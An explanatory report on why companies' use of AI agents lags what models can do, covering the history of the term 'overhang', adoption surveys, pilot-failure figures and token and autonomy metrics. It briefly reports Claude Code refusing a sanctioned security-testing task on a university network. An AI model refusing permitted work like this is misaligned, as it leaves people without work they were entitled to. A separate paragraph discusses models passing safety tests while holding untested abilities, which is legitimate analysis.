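# Why companies' use of AI agents lags what the models can do

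## What does it mean to say that companies lag behind AI's capability?

An AI agent is an AI system that can use tools to run code, change records or send messages, whereas a plain chatbot only answers questions. Agents can now do much of the office and software work that companies pay people for, yet most companies still do most of that work without them. One explanation, common among firms that sell AI, is that agents start with very little information about how a company runs, because employees have never written much of it down.

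In issue 438 of his AI research newsletter, *Import AI*, Jack Clark (2025) gave a small example of what an agent can do. Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, asked its coding agent, Claude Code, for a simulation of predators and prey in a computer-generated landscape. The agent produced a working one in about five minutes. Clark had spent several weeks on something similar a decade earlier, while teaching himself to program, and guessed that a seasoned hobbyist would need several hours. He kept adding features and within a few hours had a large program, though he found parts of the code "pretty ghastly". Anthropic has released stronger models since.

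Ronnie Chatterji, OpenAI's chief economist, told a conference in February 2026 that many employees treat a chatbot as a search engine, while others make the opposite mistake of giving it billion-dollar problems (Semafor, *AI's challenge is not the tech, but the user*, 2026). Even among monthly users of OpenAI's paid business product, 19% had never tried its data analysis tool, according to OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026).

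The two cases differ in what the agent needs to know, as well as in ambition. Clark's simulation had no employer or customers, and everything the agent needed was in his request or in public writing about programming. An agent that approves refunds for a retailer also needs to know which of the retailer's rules the staff follow and which they quietly ignore.

### Agents and adoption

An agent consists of a model and the software around it, called a harness or scaffold. The harness gives the model tools and organises the job into steps, and it can greatly affect the result. Clark describes a test in which researchers from Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and Gray Swan AI had agents and ten security professionals look for weaknesses in a real university network of about 8,000 machines. The researchers' own harness, ARTEMIS, performed at the level of the professionals, and some versions cost $18 an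 hour, compared with $60 for a human tester. Off-the-shelf Claude Code refused the task, and another agent, Incalmo, stalled early and found nothing. What AI can do therefore depends partly on the harness, and a company that buys access to a good model may still have a poor agent.

Adoption, meaning a company's use of AI in its work, has two dimensions that people often confuse. Breadth is how many firms, departments or workers use AI at all. Depth is how much of their work they hand over to it. Adoption is broad but shallow at a firm where everyone drafts emails with a chatbot, and narrow but deep at an insurer where one small team lets an agent settle routine claims from start to finish. OpenAI makes a similar distinction when it urges users to move from asking questions to delegating tasks.

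Companies usually run a limited trial, or pilot, before they put a system into production, where daily work depends on it. A pilot counts towards breadth as soon as it begins. The trade publication TechTarget cites a 2025 survey by the consultancy McKinsey in which nearly 90% of organisations used AI in at least one business function, but only about a third had begun to scale it up. Deloitte's *AI adoption to adaptation* calls adoption "easy to prove and easy to fake", and looks instead for changes in how workers think and decide, which a count of logins would miss.

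### Overhang, old and new

OpenAI's January 2026 paper defined the capability overhang as the difference between what AI tools can do and what the typical user does with them. A second OpenAI document from that month, *AI for self empowerment* (2026), compared capability with the value that people, businesses and countries get from AI at scale. A firm can narrow the first gap without narrowing the second. It might use an agent all day and gain little, for example because its staff spend the hours they saved checking the agent's work. Columbia Business School reported that Chatterji has warned against assuming that adoption guarantees higher productivity.

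OpenAI attributed the gap to a shortage of access and of "agency", by which it meant the ability and incentive to put AI to serious use. This explanation concerns users and their circumstances, and it leaves open whether unwritten company knowledge contributes much to the gap.

The word "overhang" has been used for longer in writing about AI risk, where it first referred to computers. Eliezer Yudkowsky described the idea, without using the term, in *Hard Takeoff* (2008). He argued that hardware was so far ahead of AI theory that the world was full of fast machines nobody knew how to use for thinking, and that whoever got the theory right might set off a sudden jump in AI capability. Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg used the idea in an argument about timing in *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (2010). Sandberg's summary of their talk, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010),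 used the phrase "hardware overhang".

Their reasoning depends on whether hardware or software is the last ingredient to arrive. If it is hardware, researchers build the first human-level AI as soon as they can afford a big enough machine. The AI takes up nearly all their computing power, so further growth must wait for more chips. If it is software, computers keep getting cheaper, beyond the point needed for human-level AI, while researchers wait for the missing insight. Once the software works, there is enough hardware to run many copies of it, or much faster ones, straight away. AI would therefore advance fairly gradually if it came early, but could advance very abruptly if it came late.

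AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018) kept this sense, defining the term as a situation in which the hardware for many powerful AI systems exists before the software does. LessWrong's *Computing Overhang* uses the word more loosely, applying it to new algorithms that use existing computers far more efficiently. A later post, *Taboo "compute overhang"*, tried to separate the different gaps that the term had come to cover, including the one between the first human-level AI and a better design that used the same computing power for training.

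In late 2022, Clark applied the idea of a surplus to models instead of computers. *Import AI 310* (Clark, 2022) discussed a list of 137 "emergent" abilities, which are tasks that small language models do badly and larger ones abruptly do well. Clark pointed out that people knew of these abilities only because somebody had built tests for them, and he asked about all the others that nobody had thought to test for. He called these undiscovered abilities a "capabilities overhang". When OpenAI released GPT-4 a few months later, Clark (2023) wrote in *Import AI 321* that neither the company nor its partners knew the full extent of what the model could do, and that users would find out together over years.

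Hidden abilities worry people who think AI could be dangerous. *We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad*, a post by a researcher who had studied open-source models at the AI company Conjecture, argued that developers move on to the next model before they understand the current one. A model might then pass a safety test even though it would far exceed the test's limit with better prompts or tools. Several readers disagreed about the size of the problem. One thought the gap had shrunk or held steady since GPT-4, because developers now train models by rewarding success at tasks, which draws out much of what they can do. The same reader guessed that using far more computing power on each answer might bring forward six to twelve months of progress, but at an impractical price.

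OpenAI shifts the term's meaning further, applying it to capabilities that it advertises but customers don't use, such as analysing a spreadsheet. In 2026, Boris Cherny of Anthropic offered a variant, "product overhang", which Envisioning's *Product Overhang* (2026) explains as the gap between what a model can do and what today's products get out of it. By that definition, vendors are as responsible for the gap as users are.

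The word "overhang" still suggests a sudden release, as it did in its older meaning, and this can mislead. Shulman and Sandberg had reason to expect a sudden release because working software can go onto every suitable computer at once. A company's working habits don't spread to other companies that way, so if each firm has to do its own preparation before agents are much use to it, even a very large overhang could take years to disappear.

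### What a firm knows and has not written down

Codified knowledge is knowledge recorded in a form that another person or a machine can use, such as a price list or a customer database. Tacit knowledge is what people use in their work without having put it into words, and scholars have long argued that some of it cannot be put into words at all. For example, a clerk who pays invoices might know that one supplier always quotes last year's order number, and that the finance director expects a phone call before any payment to a certain contractor, though neither fact is in the procedure manual. A new colleague would learn both within a few weeks, by making mistakes or by sitting next to her, but an agent with only the manual would reject the supplier's valid invoices and pay the contractor before anyone had called the director.

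Writing something down may not be enough either. Clark describes ChipMind, a system that researchers in China and the United States built to help language models work with computer chip specifications. The specifications were already written down, but the researchers still had to turn them into a structured map of how a chip's parts depend on one another, which the model could then query step by step. On a test of 25 hard questions, ChipMind beat the other methods by about 35% on average. Clark concluded that people will have to do a great deal of dull work to put things into a form AI can use before it can change the economy much. That work includes reformatting existing documents as well as dealing with tacit knowledge.

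### The argument in four claims

The case that unwritten knowledge holds companies back comes down to four claims:

1. A large gap exists between what AI agents can do and what companies use them for.
2. Unwritten company knowledge is a main cause of that gap.
3. Specialists who work inside a company can draw this knowledge out and make it usable by agents.
4. The gap will close slowly at first and then quickly.

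Each can be true or false separately, and they have different advocates.

OpenAI has argued most forcefully that the gap exists. In *Closing the capability gap between frontier AI and everyday use in 2026*, its product head, Fidji Simo, wrote that models can do far more than most people see in their daily use. She then described what OpenAI would build in response, including a workplace version of ChatGPT, a platform for running agents in large companies, and Codex, its agent for programmers. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, which also sells AI to businesses, had made a similar case shortly before, according to The Decoder's *AI industry finds its 2026 narrative*. The claim would be wrong if agents did much worse on real jobs than in demonstrations, because companies can't make use of abilities that agents don't have. The score on the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark built from freelance-style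 jobs, was about 16% as of Anthropic's model Fable 5, according to the newsletter post *The more capable the agent, the more Forward Deployed Engineers you hire*.

The emphasis on unwritten knowledge comes more from people who design and install systems. Thoughtworks' *Why context is the real bottleneck for AI agents* (2026) urges companies to capture their "tribal knowledge", the consultants' term for what staff know but the files don't contain. Thoughtworks is a technology consultancy that sells this kind of help. Prakash (2026), in *Architecting for the Knowledge You Can't Capture*, calls tacit knowledge the hardest requirement in enterprise AI. O'Reilly, which published the piece, sells technical training to companies. But a large gap could have other causes. Estrada (2026), in *There's a 'mismatch' between AI's abilities and the value companies are capturing*, reports that Sarah Friar,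 OpenAI's finance chief, left a meeting of finance heads at Davos with a list consisting of return on investment, clean data and simpler systems. A company could write down all its knowledge and still have trouble with any of these.

The specialists are mostly forward-deployed engineers, who work for a vendor but build and fit its product inside a customer's organisation. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, announced a $1 billion organisation of them at the end of June 2026, and Microsoft introduced its Frontier Company on the same model two days later. Convective's *The Forward-Deployed Engineer Gap* treats both announcements as bets on people over better models, though Convective itself sells AI implementation. Cohere (2026), which develops AI models for businesses, says that its engineers pass on tacit knowledge by building alongside the customer's staff. That knowledge is about how to run the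 new system. For agents to learn how a company works, the customer also has to pass knowledge to the vendor. Engineers might also get an agent working mainly by connecting databases and writing software, in which case their success would be weak evidence that missing knowledge had been the obstacle.

The advocates disagree about when the gap will close. Salesforce, which sells agents, cites an adoption curve of five to ten years for major digital technologies. It says business infrastructure often takes longer than consumer products because a company has to reach internal agreement and redesign its processes. Friar says experience is already closing the gap, but OpenAI warns in its own paper that it may widen as some countries pull ahead of others. The research firm Forrester, in *Forward-Deployed Engineers Are The Training Wheels For AI Reinvention*, expects vendors' engineers to give way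 to permanent teams on the customer's payroll, which would help if those teams could carry on unaided. For the gap to close quickly, later deployments would also have to take less labour than earlier ones. If the hundredth customer needed as many engineers for as many months as the first, most companies would still be waiting for help even if every deployment succeeded.

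## How many companies use AI and agents, and how deeply?

About a quarter of American companies with employees were using AI in autumn 2026, according to the US Census Bureau. Surveys of executives put the share at two thirds or more. The surveys have different kinds of respondents and define use differently, and few distinguish agents from chatbots.

### The official count

The Census figure comes from the Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which covers US businesses with employees, except farms. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) describes a sample of about 1.2 million businesses, which the Census Bureau splits into six panels. One panel gets the questionnaire every two weeks, so each business receives it once every twelve weeks for a year. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note (Allen, 2026), puts the number of replies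 at about 20,000 a round in late 2025, or roughly one in ten of the businesses asked. This low response rate may not matter much here. It would be a serious weakness if keen users of AI were especially likely to reply, but most of the survey concerns other things. In the Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey* (2025) questionnaire, the first question on AI is number 23, after questions on sales, staffing, prices and the weather.

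For the first two years of its AI question, the Bureau asked whether a business had used AI in the previous two weeks "in producing goods or services". *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that 3.7% said yes in September 2023 and about 10% in late 2025. In November 2025 the Bureau widened the question to AI use "in any of its business functions", so a plumbing firm that used AI only to write its advertisements now counted. The rate immediately rose to about 17%. Companies had not changed their habits in a few weeks, so roughly two in five of the businesses now counted as users had probably been using AI already without meeting the old definition. The effect was largest in manufacturing, where Allen found that the reported rate rose by 159%, against 47% in professional services. Because of the change in wording, joining the two series overstates the growth in AI use.

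Use has grown steadily since then. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultant's compilation of the Census results, puts the national rate at 17.3% in mid-November 2025, 19.8% in April 2026 and 24.6% in early October. The Bureau then changed the question again. An executive order led it to ask about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note in brackets that this used to be called AI (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). The first round with the new wording gave 24.2% and the next, for the two weeks to 1 November, gave 25.0%, so the new name doesn't seem to have deterred many respondents.

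Businesses have also become better at predicting their own AI use. A working paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis compared the share of businesses that expected to use AI within six months with the share that did (reported in TechInformed, 2026). In the third quarter of 2023, the expected increase was more than 25% and the actual increase was 14%. In the last quarter of 2025, just over 20% expected to be using AI six months later, and slightly more than 21% were.

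Europe's official figures fall in the same range. Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, found that 20% of EU enterprises with at least ten workers used AI in 2025, up from 13.5% in 2024. The share was about 55% among those with 250 or more workers, compared with 40.7% of American firms of the same size in October 2026, according to Willison's chart of the Census data. Large European companies are unlikely to be so far ahead. Eurostat asks firms whether they use any of a list of technologies, which tends to remind people of things they would otherwise forget, whereas the Census asks one general question about the past two weeks.

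### Why the surveys disagree

Allen compared three American surveys from the end of 2025. The Census Bureau found that 18% of firms used AI. In the Real-Time Population Survey, which asks individuals, 41% of the workforce said they used generative AI (the kind that writes text or makes images) for their jobs. The Survey of Business Uncertainty, which the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta sends to executives, gave 78%.

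The last of these is an employment-weighted rate, which counts each firm in proportion to its number of workers. For example, a town might have nine shops that employ ten people each and don't use AI, and one factory that employs 910 people and does. The ordinary rate is 10%, because one firm in ten uses AI. The employment-weighted rate is 91%, because 910 of the town's 1,000 workers are at the factory. It would still be 91% if only one person at the factory used AI.

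Real figures show the same effect, but it is smaller. The table lists Allen's breakdown of American firms and jobs alongside the rates of AI use from Willison's chart. Those rates are averages of the six Census rounds up to early October 2026.

| Employees | Share of firms | Share of jobs | Firms using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–49 | 95% | 26.6% | about 23% |
| 50–99 | 2.6% | 7.6% | 27.9% |
| 100–249 | 1.5% | 9.7% | 33.5% |
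| 250 or more | 0.9% | 56.2% | 40.7% |

Weighting by firms gives:

0.95 × 23 + 0.026 × 27.9 + 0.015 × 33.5 + 0.009 × 40.7 ≈ 23.4%

Weighting by jobs gives:

0.266 × 23 + 0.076 × 27.9 + 0.097 × 33.5 + 0.562 × 40.7 ≈ 34.4%

The first number depends almost entirely on small firms, and the second mostly on large ones. The second is also somewhat too low, because the calculation treats all firms with 250 or more workers alike, even though the largest of them use AI more than the rest. When the Bureau weighted each business by its own headcount, the rate for the winter of 2025–26 was 32% rather than 18%, according to the abstract of *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*.

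Allen thinks the three surveys disagree mainly because they differ in who they sample and what they count. That seems doubtful for the executives' survey, because weighting the Census results by employment closes only 14 of the 60 percentage points between 18% and 78%. The executives' survey also gives a rate of 69.4% when every firm in its sample counts equally, although large firms make up a far greater share of that sample than of firms in the country.

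Differences in the questions probably explain much of the rest. The survey of executives listed seven technologies, including robotics, self-driving vehicles and machine learning for data processing, and counted a firm as an adopter if it used any of them. When Allen looked only at large language models, the technology behind chatbots and agents, the employment-weighted rate fell from 78% to 54%. Who answers matters too. About one in ten respondents to the Census survey say they don't know whether their business uses AI. Senior executives should know, but Allen points out that they may feel some pressure to report AI use as a step towards efficiency.

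In the Census's winter supplement, 23% of firms, or 41% weighted by employment, said that their employees used AI in work tasks. In the workers' survey, 41% of workers reported using generative AI themselves. The two figures should not match, because the Census figure covers everyone who works at a firm where anybody uses AI. For 41% of all workers to be users, everyone at those firms would have to use it. The surveys differ in their definitions and periods, and the workers' survey is not limited to private employers, but the most likely explanation is that many people use AI at work without the knowledge of whoever fills in the Census form. Allen doubts that such hidden use still explains much of the difference between surveys, because executives report such high rates. But the executives and the people who answer the Census may not be equally well informed.

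Payment data provide another measure of adoption. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) reports that 55.9% of customers of Ramp, a company that handles business spending, paid for an AI product in September 2026. The index covers more than 85,000 of those customers. The FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, uses Ramp's data but describes the result as more than half of all businesses. Companies that use modern spending software are probably quicker to buy AI. The measure also misses free tools and AI features inside other software, and it counts subscriptions that nobody uses.

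The highest rate of use, nearly nine in ten, comes from McKinsey's 2026 survey and is about the same as the year before. Benaich notes that 36% of the 1,719 respondents worked at organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue. Very few of the world's companies are that large, so the survey is weak evidence about the typical firm.

The Census is the best source for the share of American businesses that use AI, and its figure is about 25%. The share of people who work somewhere that uses AI is much higher, but no one has established how much higher. Estimates from the Census and the executives' survey differ by more than a factor of two, even after weighting.

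### What the adopters do with it

Most companies that use AI use it in only a few business functions. About 117,000 businesses responded to the winter supplement, which covered 15 functions, from production to legal work. Among those that used AI, 57% used it in three functions or fewer. If 18% of American firms used AI, about 8% of all American firms used it in four or more functions.

Bonney and colleagues found that the most common uses were in sales and marketing (52% of adopters), strategy and business development (45%) and information technology (41%). Distribution, production and purchasing were the least common. Among businesses whose employees used generative AI, 85% reported using it for writing or editing, and about half for looking things up. This is roughly the pattern to expect if AI works best on tasks that require little knowledge of the company. A chatbot can improve an advertisement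 without seeing the stock records, but it needs them to reorder parts. But the same pattern would appear if companies had started with tasks that consist of text, or with those where mistakes do little harm, so it doesn't establish which explanation is right.

The supplement also asked whether AI had performed a task previously done by an employee, supplemented or enhanced an employee's task, or introduced a new task. Businesses could choose more than one answer, but 66% of adopters said only that AI had supplemented or enhanced a task. Among businesses that had handed employees' tasks over to AI, 71% said they had handed over only a small number. Only 2% of firms reported that AI had reduced their employment.

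These answers are consistent with broad, shallow adoption, but respondents may interpret "task" differently. An accountant who has AI draft a whole report and then corrects it might say that AI enhanced her task, or that it performed the task and left her with a new one. Two firms that use AI in the same way could therefore give different answers.

The time people spend using AI is easier to interpret. In November 2025, 41% of workers said they used generative AI for their jobs, but only 12% had used it every day in the previous week, according to Allen. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 69% of their firms used AI, and more than two thirds of the executives used it regularly themselves, but for an average of only an hour and a half a week. Nine in ten said AI had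 not affected employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years.

In the Census supplement, businesses that used AI in more functions and more tasks reported stronger commercial performance. AI may improve performance, or thriving businesses may have the money and time for new technology. A survey taken at one moment cannot show which explanation is right.

AI use is growing fastest among larger companies. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) found that between December 2025 and May 2026, AI use increased among firms with 20 or more employees but did not change significantly among smaller ones. By October, the rate among firms with at least 250 employees had risen from around 30% to around 40% in about eight months, according to Willison's figures. Use also varies widely by industry. In the spring, 39.7% of businesses in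 the information sector (which includes software and publishing) used AI, compared with about 14% in retail.

### How much of the use involves agents?

Official statistics don't show how many companies use agents or how deeply companies use AI. The Census questionnaire listed "virtual agents" as an example of AI, but that is an old term for customer-service chatbots. A business that has an agent running its accounts also gives the same "yes" as one whose owner asks a chatbot for slogans.

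In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), 40% of respondents from organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue said they were scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Among smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%. About two in ten respondents overall said they were scaling agents that write software. "Scaling" can mean anything from extending agents to a second department to using them across the whole company. McKinsey also has a commercial interest in the subject, because it advises companies on such projects.

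The most detailed evidence comes from OpenAI, which can see how its customers use its products. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) covers organisations that adopted ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's product for large customers, between January 2024 and March 2026. It measures use in output tokens, the small pieces of text that a model produces. Its closer analysis of who was using the product six months after their employer adopted it covers 1,764 organisations and 17.4 million messages. Software sorted the messages from 973 of these organisations by type of task, so no researcher had to read them.

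Total output grew sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026. Output from organisations that had already adopted by June 2025 grew nearly fourfold, accounting for about half of the total increase. This is good evidence that use deepens after a company signs up, but not that the benefits grow at the same rate, because a model that gives longer answers will raise the token count even if people ask it the same questions.

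Use accelerated in early 2026 among all the groups of customers at once, whether they had joined in 2024 or late 2025. If slow preparation had been the main thing holding each company back, companies that started later should have seen use take off later. The simultaneous rise suggests a cause that affected all of them together, such as a better model or new features. This is only weak evidence against the importance of company knowledge, though, because almost all of this use was ordinary chatbot use. ChatGPT Enterprise increasingly came with Codex, OpenAI's agent, but Chatterji and colleagues found that tools other than agents produced the overwhelming majority of the output up to March 2026.

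The adopters tended to be large companies. Chatterji and colleagues matched a sample of customers to the accounts of companies listed on US stock markets. The median adopter had revenue of about $2.3 billion and 2,934 employees, compared with about $210 million and 424 employees for the median of other listed companies. Companies in the top 5% by revenue were 9.8 percentage points more likely to adopt than the rest. Among adopters, however, larger companies used the product less per employee.

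Adoption may also depend on a company's past complementary investment, economists' term for the spending on processes, training, data and organisation that a new technology needs before it brings a return. Chatterji and colleagues approximated this with past spending on sales and administration, and found that companies that had spent more per employee were more likely to adopt. When they excluded technology firms and other research-intensive industries, the estimated effect halved and was no longer statistically significant. The equivalent result for research spending still held. None of these comparisons establishes a cause, and the "non-adopters" include companies that bought AI from another provider. This second problem has grown, because by the autumn of 2026 more Ramp customers were paying Anthropic than OpenAI.

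Many kinds of staff used the product within the adopting organisations. Engineers and other technical staff made up about 11% of weekly users at the average firm, and managers and directors about 24%. Early-career staff sent eight or nine more messages a week than the average user at the same company. More than half of users did some documentation or technical writing in a given week. OpenAI did not know how many people each company employed in each role, so these figures don't measure what share of a firm's lawyers, for example, used the product.

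A companion study, *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), compared how individuals, organisations and OpenAI's own staff used ChatGPT and the agent Codex. In the four weeks to 11 June 2026, 17.3% of active users in organisations used Codex at least once, but Codex produced 63.3% of the output tokens that organisations generated with the two products. The average Codex user in an organisation therefore got about ten times as much text from Codex as the average user in an organisation got from ChatGPT.

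Companies moved some way toward agents in the spring of 2026, but the two studies cannot show how far. The second study ends more than two months later and includes OpenAI's Business plan as well as Enterprise, so some of the contrast may come from a different mix of customers. Token counts also exaggerate an agent's share of the work. An agent that writes a program, runs it, finds a mistake and writes it again uses far more tokens than a chatbot that answers a question, but writing the program twice does not double its value to the customer. The products also overlap, as Johnston and colleagues acknowledge. About 22% of exchanges with ChatGPT used some outside tool, and only about 60% of those with Codex did.

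A small number of heavy users account for most of Codex's output. Among engineers in organisations, Codex produced 88.3% of all tokens but only 26.8% of the average engineer's, because many engineers did not use it at all. Among legal staff, the figures were 17.6% and 1.9%. Two thirds of Codex users in organisations never had more than one agent working at a time during the week studied. Only 30.4% used a "skill", a set of saved instructions for a recurring job, which can give an agent a company's own procedures.

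OpenAI's own staff used agents much more heavily. Codex produced 99.8% of the tokens inside the company, 96.2% of its users there had used a skill that week, and only about one in ten kept to a single agent at a time. In January 2026 the legal and recruiting departments hardly used Codex. By early April it accounted for about 20% of their output, and within another month for about 75%. During this period the company was running training sessions and collecting feedback across departments.

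Johnston and colleagues conclude from the comparison that use must depend on access to files and systems, managers' expectations, workers' skills, and arrangements for checking the results, because it varies among people who have the same model. The argument is sound but limited, because OpenAI differs from its customers in nearly every respect at once. Its staff know the models unusually well, face no limits on how much they use them, and do a lot of work that resembles what Codex was built for. Unwritten knowledge may be partly what holds other companies back, but the comparison can't separate its effect from those of price, permission or practice. OpenAI's lawyers took up the agent within months, even though they presumably have as many unwritten rules as lawyers elsewhere.

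### Do 95% of AI pilots fail?

The best-known number about companies and AI comes from *The GenAI Divide*, a report that Aditya Challapally and colleagues at MIT's Project NANDA published in July 2025. They wrote that only 5% of AI pilots were producing substantial value and that the rest had no measurable effect on profit. Newspapers shortened this to the claim that 95% of pilots fail.

The report drew on interviews with people from 52 organisations, answers from 153 senior leaders at industry conferences, and a review of more than 300 publicly announced AI projects. The 5% is the share of organisations that had put a task-specific AI tool into successful use, while 60% had considered one and 20% had piloted one.

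Out of every 100 organisations, that means 40 had never looked at such a tool, 40 had looked but not run a pilot, and 20 had run one. Of those 20, 5 had succeeded and 15 had not, or not yet, so the success rate among organisations that tried was one in four. A failure rate of 75% is still high, but 80 of the 95 organisations in the famous figure had not run a pilot.

The same chart also covered general chatbots such as ChatGPT, which headlines about "AI pilots" left out. Half of the organisations had piloted one and 40% had put one into use, so four in five pilots succeeded.

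Even the one-in-four figure is uncertain. Five per cent of 52 organisations is fewer than three, so one or two different interviews could have changed the result considerably. A specialised tool counted as a success only if users or executives said it had brought a marked and lasting improvement in productivity or profit, which is a stricter test than being in production. Companies often can't trace profit to a single piece of software, and a pilot still running at the time of the interview could not count as a success. Challapally and colleagues described the figures as a rough indication from interviews, not official company data. Project NANDA also develops technology for networks of AI agents, and the report recommended related tools.

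People who stress unwritten knowledge often cite the report because Challapally and colleagues attributed the failures to most tools not remembering feedback or adapting to how a company worked. That may well be true, but the evidence for it is what interviewees believed had gone wrong, and the 95% figure does not support it further.

Larger surveys give a less bleak picture of the returns, though still not a good one. Nine in ten executives told Yotzov and colleagues that AI had not affected jobs or productivity, but they were describing whole firms, including firms that barely used AI, rather than particular projects. Benaich reports that 37% of respondents to McKinsey's 2026 survey credited AI with at least some increase in operating profit. To find a true failure rate, researchers would need to list pilots as they began, decide in advance what would count as success, and follow each one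 to its end. They would also need recent pilots. The interviews for *The GenAI Divide* took place in the first half of 2025, and OpenAI released the first, limited version of Codex only in April of that year.

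## Can unused capability be measured?

A capability overhang is the difference between what AI models could do and what people use them for, so measuring it requires both quantities in the same units. If an agent could process 80 of an office's 100 weekly invoices correctly and the staff give it 30, the unused capability is 50 invoices a week. But a researcher who knows only that the agent scored 80% on an accounting exam and that the staff log in three times a day can't calculate the gap. OpenAI and Anthropic have both tried to measure it from records of how people use their products.

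### Heavy users and typical users

In its January 2026 paper on the overhang, OpenAI counted the reasoning tokens ChatGPT produced for subscribers to Plus, its $20-a-month individual plan. Reasoning tokens are the text a model generates while it works through a problem, and harder questions usually take more of them. The subscriber at the 95th percentile used seven times as many as the median subscriber. Heavy users also got almost three times as much reasoning per message. The average OpenAI employee used 15 times as much as the typical subscriber, even without counting Codex.

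OpenAI called the gap between users "a practical measure of the capability overhang", though it conceded in a footnote that the measure was imperfect because it didn't capture the most the tools could do. That is a serious flaw. If OpenAI released a much better model and nobody changed their habits, the overhang would grow, but the ratio of heavy users' use to typical users' use would stay at seven. If every subscriber doubled their use, the overhang would presumably shrink, but the ratio would still be seven. If only the heaviest users lost interest, the ratio would fall even though more capability was going unused.

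Heavy users may also do different work from light users. A physicist and a florist can both subscribe to Plus, and the florist may have no use for seven times as much reasoning. If two people do the same work, the heavier user's results can show that the model is capable of more than the lighter user asks of it, but OpenAI did not match subscribers by job.

OpenAI's comparison of countries has a similar weakness. Pakistan, Morocco and Vietnam had the highest average use of reasoning among Plus subscribers. As OpenAI acknowledges, the $20 subscription takes a larger share of income in poorer countries, so perhaps only the keenest users subscribe there.

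Even among people with the same job, those who use more computation don't necessarily get more useful work done. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) had agents built on eight models attempt 500 programming problems four times each. On average, the most expensive of the four runs used about twice as many tokens as the cheapest, and in extreme cases one run used 30 times as many as another on the same problem. Accuracy rose slightly from the cheapest run to the next cheapest and then levelled off. In the expensive runs, the agents kept reopening and re-editing the same files, so much of the extra computation probably achieved nothing.

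Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Era's Lines of Code?*, found a similarly weak relationship inside a company. They followed 404 engineers at JetBrains, which makes programming tools, for five weeks in the summer of 2026, and compared each engineer's use of coding agents with their number of commits (saved sets of code changes). When engineers used twice as many tokens as usual in a week, they made only about 10% more commits. At that rate, a sevenfold increase in tokens would go with about 30% more commits, with an uncertainty range of 6% to 86%. Among weeks with similar numbers of commits, token use at the 90th percentile was 39 to 240 times that at the 10th.

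Commits leave out design, code review and research, and JetBrains staff said in a separate survey that they used agents for much besides coding. Some of the extra tokens may therefore have gone to valuable work that doesn't appear in commits. Agarwal and colleagues could not separate that work from waste, because the records showed how many tokens each engineer used but not what they were used for.

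Token counts become even less informative when managers reward high use. Fortune (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that Amazon employees had run the company's AI tool on trivial tasks to climb a leaderboard.

Some evidence supports OpenAI's approach. In a survey of 9,000 workers that OpenAI cites, those who used more advanced features reported saving more time. In the June report of its Economic Index, a series on how people use its Claude models, Anthropic (2026) found that conversations about the tasks of better-paid occupations tended to use more tokens. For example, conversations about marketing managers' tasks used about 2.5 times as many tokens as those about editors' tasks, and marketing managers earn about twice as much. But conversations about pharmacists' tasks used about a twentieth as many tokens as those about statistical assistants' tasks, even though pharmacists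 earn nearly three times as much. Token counts may give a rough idea of the kind of work people bring to AI, but they are a poor guide to whether one subscriber gets more out of it than another.

### How long agents work alone

To measure how much freedom people give agents, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed records of Claude Code and nearly a million individual actions by agents that other companies had built on Claude. It concluded that there was a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice.

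Anthropic's main evidence was the length of a turn in Claude Code, measured from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months. But the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. It then fell somewhat, which Anthropic suggests was partly because the number of users doubled and partly because people returned from their holiday projects to more limited tasks at work.

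Turns lengthened smoothly, without the jumps at each model release that would be expected if better models were the only cause. Anthropic inferred that existing models could already work alone for longer than users had been letting them. This is reasonable evidence that some capability was going unused in October, but it doesn't show how much was still unused in January. The rise may also have been smooth because people moved to new models gradually, or because Anthropic improves the product daily, as it says it does.

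Anthropic also looked at its own staff's use of Claude Code. Between August and December 2025, the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Anthropic released stronger models during those months, so both changes could have come from the new models rather than from staff using more of what the earlier models could already do.

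The length of a turn is an awkward measure of autonomy. A faster model finishes the same job sooner and so appears less autonomous, while an agent that gets stuck appears more so. In 17% of the interruptions that Anthropic analysed, the user stepped in because Claude was slow, had stalled or was doing too much. A median turn of 45 seconds also isn't a sign of excessive caution or wasted ability if most requests are small, such as correcting one line of code.

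People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code act without asking permission at each step in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% among people with about 750 sessions. Yet experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns, against 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic explains this as a shift from approving every step to watching for trouble. If so, part of the gap exists because users need time to learn this skill. But the default settings require approval, and some people may have taken a while to change them. People who reach 750 sessions also liked the tool enough to keep using it, so they may have been more trusting from the start.

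The reasons that agents stop also affect what counts as unused capability. When Claude stopped on its own, it needed a password or other access 12% of the time and clarification of a vague request 13% of the time. When people interrupted it, they were supplying missing technical context or corrections 32% of the time. Claude sorted these reasons itself, and the last category mixes missing information with mistakes. But an agent that lacks a password or a fact about the company can't do more in that workplace, whatever it could do in a test. Such cases belong in the overhang only if the term means what the model could do after someone had prepared the workplace for it.

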